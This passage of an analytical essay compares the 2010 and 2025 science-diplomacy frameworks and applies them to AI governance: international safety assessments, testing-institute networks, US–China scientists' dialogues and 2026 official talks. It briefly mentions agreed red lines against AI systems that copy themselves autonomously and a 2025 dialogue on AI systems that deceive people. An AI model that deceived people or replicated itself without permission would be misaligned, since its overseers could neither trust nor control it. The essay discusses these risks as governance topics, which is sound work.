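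The revised framework has two dimensions instead of three. Science impacting diplomacy covers how science interacts with diplomatic objectives, and diplomacy impacting science covers how diplomacy engages with scientific work. The stated reasons for the change were that the old labels were worded similarly and overlapped in practice. However, the new labels are also similar, since they use the same three words in a different order.

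### Universal values and research security

The 2010 report named rationality, transparency and universality as the values of science and described them as "the same the world over". The Royal Society's press release repeated the claim. It mattered to the argument for science for diplomacy because, if scientists in hostile countries already share values, they have something to build on when their governments do not. Some evidence supported this at the time. After Iran's disputed election in June 2009, Iranian scientists appealed to colleagues abroad to keep up contact.

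By January 2024, *Science diplomacy – 15 years on*, the summary of the London roundtable, had reported that leading scientific countries do not always share research values or guiding norms. In their 2025 report, the Royal Society and AAAS quoted the 2010 statement that scientific values are "the same the world over" and contradicted it, giving the example of data sharing, where countries rank privacy, national security and intellectual property differently. The report later says instead that scientific evidence is "the same the world over", while the value systems that people bring to it vary. This claim is easier to defend but gives less support to science for diplomacy, because two physicists who agree about a measurement may still disagree about whether to publish it.

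The treatment of dual use also changed. The 2010 report mentioned it briefly, alongside visa rules, as a reason for security controls. The 2025 report says its predecessor mostly treated these controls as obstacles to overcome when it should have treated them as limits to respect. The risk was already known in 2010. As the 2023 discussion paper notes, A. Q. Khan's network had exploited weak points in global supply chains to help provide nuclear and missile technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. The 2010 report had used Libya as its example of a country that had signed a science agreement with the United States.

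Research security is now one of the main subjects, as the 2025 report shows. It includes the theft of intellectual property and the military use of research, which is hard to judge where a state deliberately merges civilian and military work. The Royal Society and AAAS ask researchers to find out what their partners intend and who is behind them. They ask officials to specify whether each control is meant to stop military use, theft or something else. They also warn that bans across large areas of research can do more harm than good. American experience supports this warning. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, which prosecuted suspected spies in industry and universities, after critics called it an overreach. The Royal Society and AAAS acknowledge that the effect of such measures on science diplomacy is not yet clear, so they can advise governments to balance security against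 openness but cannot specify the right balance.

### Fitting the old dimensions into the new ones

The 2025 report states where two of the old dimensions fit among the new ones, and its description of those new dimensions makes clear where the third fits. Its examples do not always match this placement.

| 2010 dimension | Its place in the 2025 framework | Where the 2025 report discusses examples |
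|---|---|---|
| Science in diplomacy | Science impacting diplomacy | The same: the IPCC, national academies, science advisers |
| Diplomacy for science | Diplomacy impacting science | The same: shared facilities, joint funding, visas |
| Science for diplomacy | Science impacting diplomacy | Diplomacy impacting science: soft power, track two, agreements made to improve relations |
| None | Diplomacy impacting science | The same: sanctions, limits on visiting scholars, research security |

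The third row is a contradiction, though an understandable one. When two governments sign a research agreement to improve relations, diplomacy affects science first. If the plan works, the science then affects diplomacy. Each new dimension covers one half of this sequence, so a project that goes through both halves will always fit both dimensions.

Neither of the two obvious rules for settling such cases reproduces the report's own classifications. The first sorts activities by which side started them. The report compares the field to a bridge and says that collaboration can begin at either end. This rule puts agreements between governments under diplomacy impacting science, as the report does, but it also puts the IPCC there, because intergovernmental bodies set it up. The report puts the IPCC under science impacting diplomacy. The second rule sorts activities by which side they affect.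 It puts the IPCC where the report does, but it moves track two, which exists to influence official diplomacy, to science impacting diplomacy.

The revision improves on the old definitions, which had no room for governments that restrict science and so could not account for CERN's break with Russia. The revised framework includes sanctions, and the Royal Society explains how they work: trade sanctions keep out equipment, financial sanctions stop institutions from sending each other money, and weapons sanctions can catch civilian projects that use dual-use instruments. Research on Mount Paektu, a volcano on the border between China and North Korea, shows why this is useful. British and American researchers have studied the volcano with North Korean colleagues, and in 2023 the Royal Society used their work as an example of science easing diplomatic tensions. The work continued only because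 it received an exemption from UN sanctions. The 2025 framework covers the sanctions and the exemption as well as the cooperation, which the 2010 framework already described.

The new scheme's two dimensions no longer record purpose, although the text around the framework discusses motives at length. Agreements to build a better telescope, mend relations or outdo a third country all count as diplomacy impacting science. Without a test of motive, the dimensions also do little to prevent overuse of the term "science diplomacy". The 2025 report says that "if science diplomacy is everything, it is nothing", but under its scheme even a visa application by the Malaysian and German researchers counts as diplomacy impacting science.

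Turekian and Gluckman also describe changes in the field in terms of purpose. In *Science Diplomacy and the Rise of Technopoles*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they wrote that the influence of science was increasingly tied to countries' own strategic and economic interests. They took this further in an editorial in *Science* in August 2025. According to *A new framework for science diplomacy*, a post about the editorial on the blog Living on the Real World, they say that governments first hoped science diplomacy would build trust, then wanted faster scientific progress, and now look for deals with quick returns. Unlike the two dimensions of 2025, the 2017 categories could be used to describe part of that shift.

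### Reactions and the European alternative

Adamson, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?*, replied in April that the new framework had replaced optimism with realism but still oversimplified the messy realities of power, politics and expertise. They would prefer to see science diplomacy as a way to navigate complexity rather than create harmony. Their criticism is fair when applied to the two dimensions, which treat science and diplomacy as single blocks and don't distinguish strong countries from weak ones. It is less fair when applied to the rest of the 2025 report, which discusses sanctions, rivalry and unequal partnerships at length. The report also partly answers the criticism by describing science diplomacy as a practical activity and stating that "burying it in complex theoretical frameworks is of no value". That is a reasonable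 preference in a guide for officials, but it doesn't help historians or anyone else who wants to know why one project worked and another failed.

Some historians would go further and question the whole idea of science diplomacy. *Reframing science and diplomacy in times of disruption*, a paper given in Edinburgh in July 2026, argues that the idea is rooted in the Cold War, when two blocs dominated international relations, and is poorly suited to the present. It recommends borrowing from research on science and imperialism.

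The European Union produced its own report on science diplomacy in 2025. According to Opinion Global's *The Death—and Rebirth—of Science Diplomacy*, the report's new idea is that scientists should learn diplomatic skills such as tact, negotiation and sensitivity to other cultures, and use them even in settings that look purely scientific. Choong, Mohd Shah and Yap (2025), in *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem*, describe a very similar idea, "diplomacy in science", as a fourth dimension and credit it to Gjedssø Bertelsen and colleagues. They still begin with the three dimensions of 2010, and list the fourth alongside the Royal Society and AAAS revision as one of several developments in the field.

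Adding a fourth dimension of this kind changes the framework less than the Royal Society and AAAS's own revision does, because it leaves the original three dimensions and their purposes in place. But those three concern relations between countries, while diplomacy in science is a skill, close to the looser dictionary sense of handling affairs without arousing hostility. A chemist can need it in an authorship dispute that involves no government. The two approaches also differ over scientists' roles. The Royal Society and AAAS want scientists to learn how diplomacy works, but warn them not to blur the line between scientist and diplomat. The European proposal asks scientists to behave more like diplomats in their own work, which makes that line harder to keep.

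## Applying the three dimensions to artificial intelligence

### Writers who cite the framework

Writers on AI governance who cite the 2010 framework tend to name its three dimensions, note that they are broad, and then use a different scheme.

DiploFoundation, a training and research organisation that the governments of Malta and Switzerland set up in 2002, included a section on approaching AI through science diplomacy as early as January 2019, in its report *Mapping the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence for the conduct of diplomacy*. The report's main advice, however, was about how foreign ministries should organise themselves. At the launch, according to Höne and Chivot's *Event Recap*, Höne suggested that ministries measure their own work on AI, teach their staff what AI is, and set up a small unit to experiment with it.

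The same report has a separate three-part typology of AI in diplomacy, which is easy to confuse with the three dimensions. AI can be a topic that diplomats negotiate about, such as autonomous weapons. It can be a tool they use, for instance to get through large volumes of text. It can also change the environment they work in by shifting power between countries. None of this has to involve scientists. At the launch, a Maltese attaché pointed out that Malta had one official examining European Commission proposals where other countries had two or three, and that Malta could use AI to keep up. This use of AI as a tool fits none of the 2010 dimensions.

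A workshop at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025 came closer to using the framework. The moderator, Sofie Schönborn of the Technical University of Munich, opened with the three dimensions and called them "super broad, not mutually exclusive", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #453 Leveraging Tech Science Diplomacy for Digital Cooperation* (2025). She concluded that many kinds of people can take part in science diplomacy. Her version of science in diplomacy covered policy in general, while the Royal Society's covers only foreign policy. The workshop's main AI example was a mission in which foreign academics helped Colombia's government with its AI policy. This would not be science in diplomacy under the original definition, which excludes advice on domestic policy even when the advisers are foreign.

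Oliveira, Mesquita and Lyra (2025), in *Science Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence*, cite the three dimensions once and organise much of their article around DiploFoundation's typology. They concede that the link between AI and science diplomacy is "neither necessary nor self-evident". They make the familiar objection that the 2010 definition neglects competition, and would therefore add innovation diplomacy, the use of diplomacy to strengthen a country's own capacity to develop technology. They also list six tools for cooperation on AI: agreements, networks, public engagement, scientific advice, training and digital tools. Scientific advice is clearly science in diplomacy. An agreement could be diplomacy for science or science for diplomacy, depending on the motive. They recommend agreements partly because of the "universal character of scientific discourse", an assumption that the Royal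 Society and AAAS dropped in February 2025, after the journal had accepted the article.

By contrast, *The Regulatory Challenge of AI* (van Kooten, 2026) never mentions the three dimensions and uses only the general idea that scientific cooperation can help with a political problem. Its occasion was a conference in Geneva in May 2026 under Switzerland's chairmanship of the OSCE, a security organisation that includes the United States and Russia. Van Kooten hopes that scientists can soften ideological positions by settling factual disputes, such as whether AI models are safer when developers publish their workings. The paper's example of softening is that the US government may have changed its position after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that raised fears of large-scale cyberattacks. If the position did change, the cause was a company's product, so the example provides little evidence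 about cooperation between countries' scientists.

### Scientific advice: the AI safety report and the UN panel

None of these writers sorts the main AI institutions under the three labels, so the placements below are based on the Royal Society's definitions. The International AI Safety Report is the easiest to place. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, how they might cause harm and what might reduce the danger. It counts as science in diplomacy because its main audience is governments.

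Pouget, Dennis and colleagues write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching the report in 2023. They draw the lesson from climate change that a shared, science-based picture is an important first step towards collective action. The interim version appeared at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. According to Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, led the work, and scientists from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, contributed. They were open about how uncertain the evidence was and did not insist on a single definition of safety. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

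Governments approve the wording of the IPCC's summaries, whereas the experts who write the AI report make the final decisions on its content. Skipping government approval probably makes the work faster, which is valuable when the systems under review change within months. But a government can more easily ignore a finding it never approved.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has a wider remit, covering the impacts of AI as well as its risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) recommends that the panel take on a "guiding and coordinating role" within the UN. This would go beyond science in diplomacy, because the panel would be coordinating governance as well as advising on it.

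The panel might also lose part of its audience if it took a stronger role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Yaqi Li describes the exchange in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Two international assessments are under way, so Li's claim that AI has no equivalent of the IPCC is too strong, although neither assessment has the IPCC's decades of practice or its formal influence over governments.

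### Joint research: the institute network and "CERN for AI"

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI systems, and in 2024 they announced an international network of these institutes. Chatham House hoped that the network would advance the science of AI safety, make national approaches more compatible and help the institutes share information. The network is a case of diplomacy for science because governments are arranging for technical staff in different countries to work on common problems.

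In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to China Focus. The United States had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. Li sees the renamings as a turn away from shared risk and towards competition. That seems right for the national institutes but less so for the network. Its new name describes diplomacy for science better than the old one did, because measurement, evaluation and science are research activities, while safety is a policy goal. The new name may also have made the network easier for Washington to accept, though that is a guess.

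"CERN for AI" is a nickname for proposals under which governments would pool money, computing power and researchers in a joint laboratory. Fischer and Wenger (2019) of the Center for Security Studies in Zurich made an early, related proposal for a hub in politically neutral Switzerland for the responsible and peaceful development of AI. They called this science diplomacy but did not divide it into dimensions. Their reason was political. They worried that officials increasingly saw AI as a contest between great powers, and thought a neutral hub could reduce the risk of a few powerful actors racing each other. The proposal therefore fits the same two dimensions as CERN.

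The comparison with CERN is weaker on funding. No company had a reason to build the Large Hadron Collider, so governments paid for it. Companies have strong reasons to build large AI systems, and they already own much of the necessary computing power. A joint laboratory would have to compete with them for researchers or concentrate on work they neglect. CERN can publish its results openly because few of them are dangerous, but some AI research is dual use, and the laboratory's member governments might disagree about which findings to withhold.

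### Track two: the scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western researchers together to agree on joint statements. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five of them since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. According to China Focus, the participants in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including systems that copy themselves autonomously and the use of AI to develop weapons, and the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. The Shanghai participants included Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

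This takes the form of track two diplomacy, so it is science for diplomacy. Participants do not negotiate for their governments, but according to Li, they are the people who advise those governments.

The definition's purpose, improving relations between countries, fits less well, because these scientists care more about preventing accidents and misuse that would harm everyone. They would have reason to meet even if the United States and China were on excellent terms. The Cold War meetings on arms control also aimed to reduce a shared danger, so the definition was already too narrow to cover the 2010 report's own cases.

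A second dialogue shows the older problem of overlap between the dimensions. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. Their most tangible product is a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. The 2010 report classified a very similar glossary of nuclear terms as science in diplomacy. By that precedent, the AI glossary is also science in diplomacy, although the talks that produced it belong under a different dimension.

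### Companies and export controls

The three definitions don't mention companies, but companies are hard to leave out in AI. Anyone who assesses a model's risks needs information from the company that built it, and government testers need access to the model.

Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed experts on AI governance for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The experts regarded companies' technical knowledge as essential but rated companies lowest of all the groups assessed, largely because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. They trusted academics and civil society organisations most but thought these groups had too little power to shape the outcome. Ebner and colleagues recommend involving the teams that develop the models rather than companies' policy staff. This would probably improve the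 advice, but it would do less to increase trust, since both groups work for the same companies.

Digital Watch reports that Nele Leosk, a former Estonian ambassador for digital affairs, said at the 2025 workshop that companies and even individuals often have more power than governments. The Royal Society now accepts that technology companies use science diplomacy for their own equivalent of "statecraft", with aims that may differ from any government's. The 2010 framework's purposes are public, so adding companies to its list of actors would not be enough to repair it. A company that briefs ministers about the risks of AI is giving scientific advice and may also be lobbying. According to van Kooten, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, accuses larger rivals of spreading panic so that complicated regulation will protect their monopoly. Mensch also has a commercial interest.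 Choong and colleagues describe "tech diplomacy" as a newer approach that deals directly with power relations between states and non-state actors, and this looks like a better starting point for companies.

The framework also does not cover cases in which governments use diplomacy to hold science back. The renewed science agreement between the United States and China is a mild example, because it excludes AI and semiconductors, the fields where their rivalry is most intense.

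United States export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Training and testing large AI models takes enormous numbers of these chips, so the controls limit what Chinese researchers can attempt. The 2010 framework covers the expert advice a government might take on which chips to restrict, which is science in diplomacy, but it has no category for the restriction itself. The 2025 framework classifies the restriction as diplomacy impacting science.

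### Can scientists keep politics out?

Chatham House argued in 2024 that exchanges between scientists can "depoliticize" AI safety. Governments cannot keep politics out of their own talks, even when they share an objective. Scientists work from evidence and find it easier to admit what they don't know, because they are under less pressure to sound certain.

The same article contains many of the arguments against this. National definitions of safety reflect political values, and China defines risk partly in terms of sovereignty and social stability. Scientists also have political biases, and proposals for technical standards have shown that expert bodies are open to political influence. Politicians can also co-opt independent experts or blame them.

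The participants in the dialogues seem to have handled this by choosing their subjects carefully. The scientists' published red lines concern things that any government would consider dangerous, such as software that copies itself without permission, rather than things that only some would, such as a chatbot that criticises the ruling party. Depoliticising AI safety therefore probably means leaving out the politically contested risks, which is still worthwhile if the worst risks are among those that remain.

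Li argues more boldly in China Focus that American and Chinese cooperation on AI governance research grew while cooperation on policy collapsed. In 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit and instructed its agencies, in a new action plan, to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Meanwhile the scientists' dialogues continued, and 88 people from 11 countries put their names to the Singapore Consensus, a set of priorities for AI safety research. Li attributes the difference partly to funding. Private foundations pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, whereas climate cooperation depended on national leaders and shrank when they withdrew their support.

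This explanation works better for the American side. As Li acknowledges, Chinese AI governance institutions operate closer to the state, and some have direct government ties, so Beijing could presumably stop their participation if it wished. Li's evidence also consists mainly of meetings, joint statements and the glossary, which show that contact survived but not that it changed any policy, and Li accepts that it rarely does. Independence from government protected the dialogues but also made them easy to overlook. In Washington, the people who attend them and the people who brief Congress work largely separately, and there is no mechanism for incorporating the glossary's definitions into American technical standards.

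Others expect rivalry to limit both kinds of cooperation. Turekian and Gluckman, in Issues in Science and Technology, recalled that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change ran into trouble in the United States because negotiators had reached agreement abroad but not at home. They thought AI and other digital technologies were widening such divisions. Ebner and colleagues found that cooperation is most feasible in less sensitive areas, such as training, incident reporting and shared lists of risks, where nobody has to reveal technical secrets or share computing power. On this evidence, Li is right that scientists can keep meeting through a political freeze, but rivalry still restricts what they can work on together and how much influence they have.

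### Official talks in late 2026

By September 2026, Washington and Beijing had begun to set up a bilateral framework for AI, which Li had doubted they would do under the current administration. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue had taken place as part of that month's trade consultations. During Xi Jinping's state visit a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

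Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, with the November round still to come, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

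An alert channel between governments fits none of the three dimensions. It is ordinary track one diplomacy about a technology, which falls under "AI as a topic" in DiploFoundation's typology. The order of events also supports the view that politics comes first. The two presidents agreed a trade truce in October 2025, and the AI talks then grew out of trade negotiations under a finance minister, much as the science agreement between Libya and the United States followed Libya's disarmament.

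It is unclear whether the scientists' dialogues contributed, but they may have made the subject easier to take up, since Ebner and colleagues had found incident reporting to be among the most feasible areas in July. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that experts met at Brookings in October to discuss practical steps for the official dialogue. Track two probably helps most at this stage, when officials have decided to talk and need ready-made definitions. For example, the two governments have not made clear how serious an incident must be before one warns the other through the alert channel.
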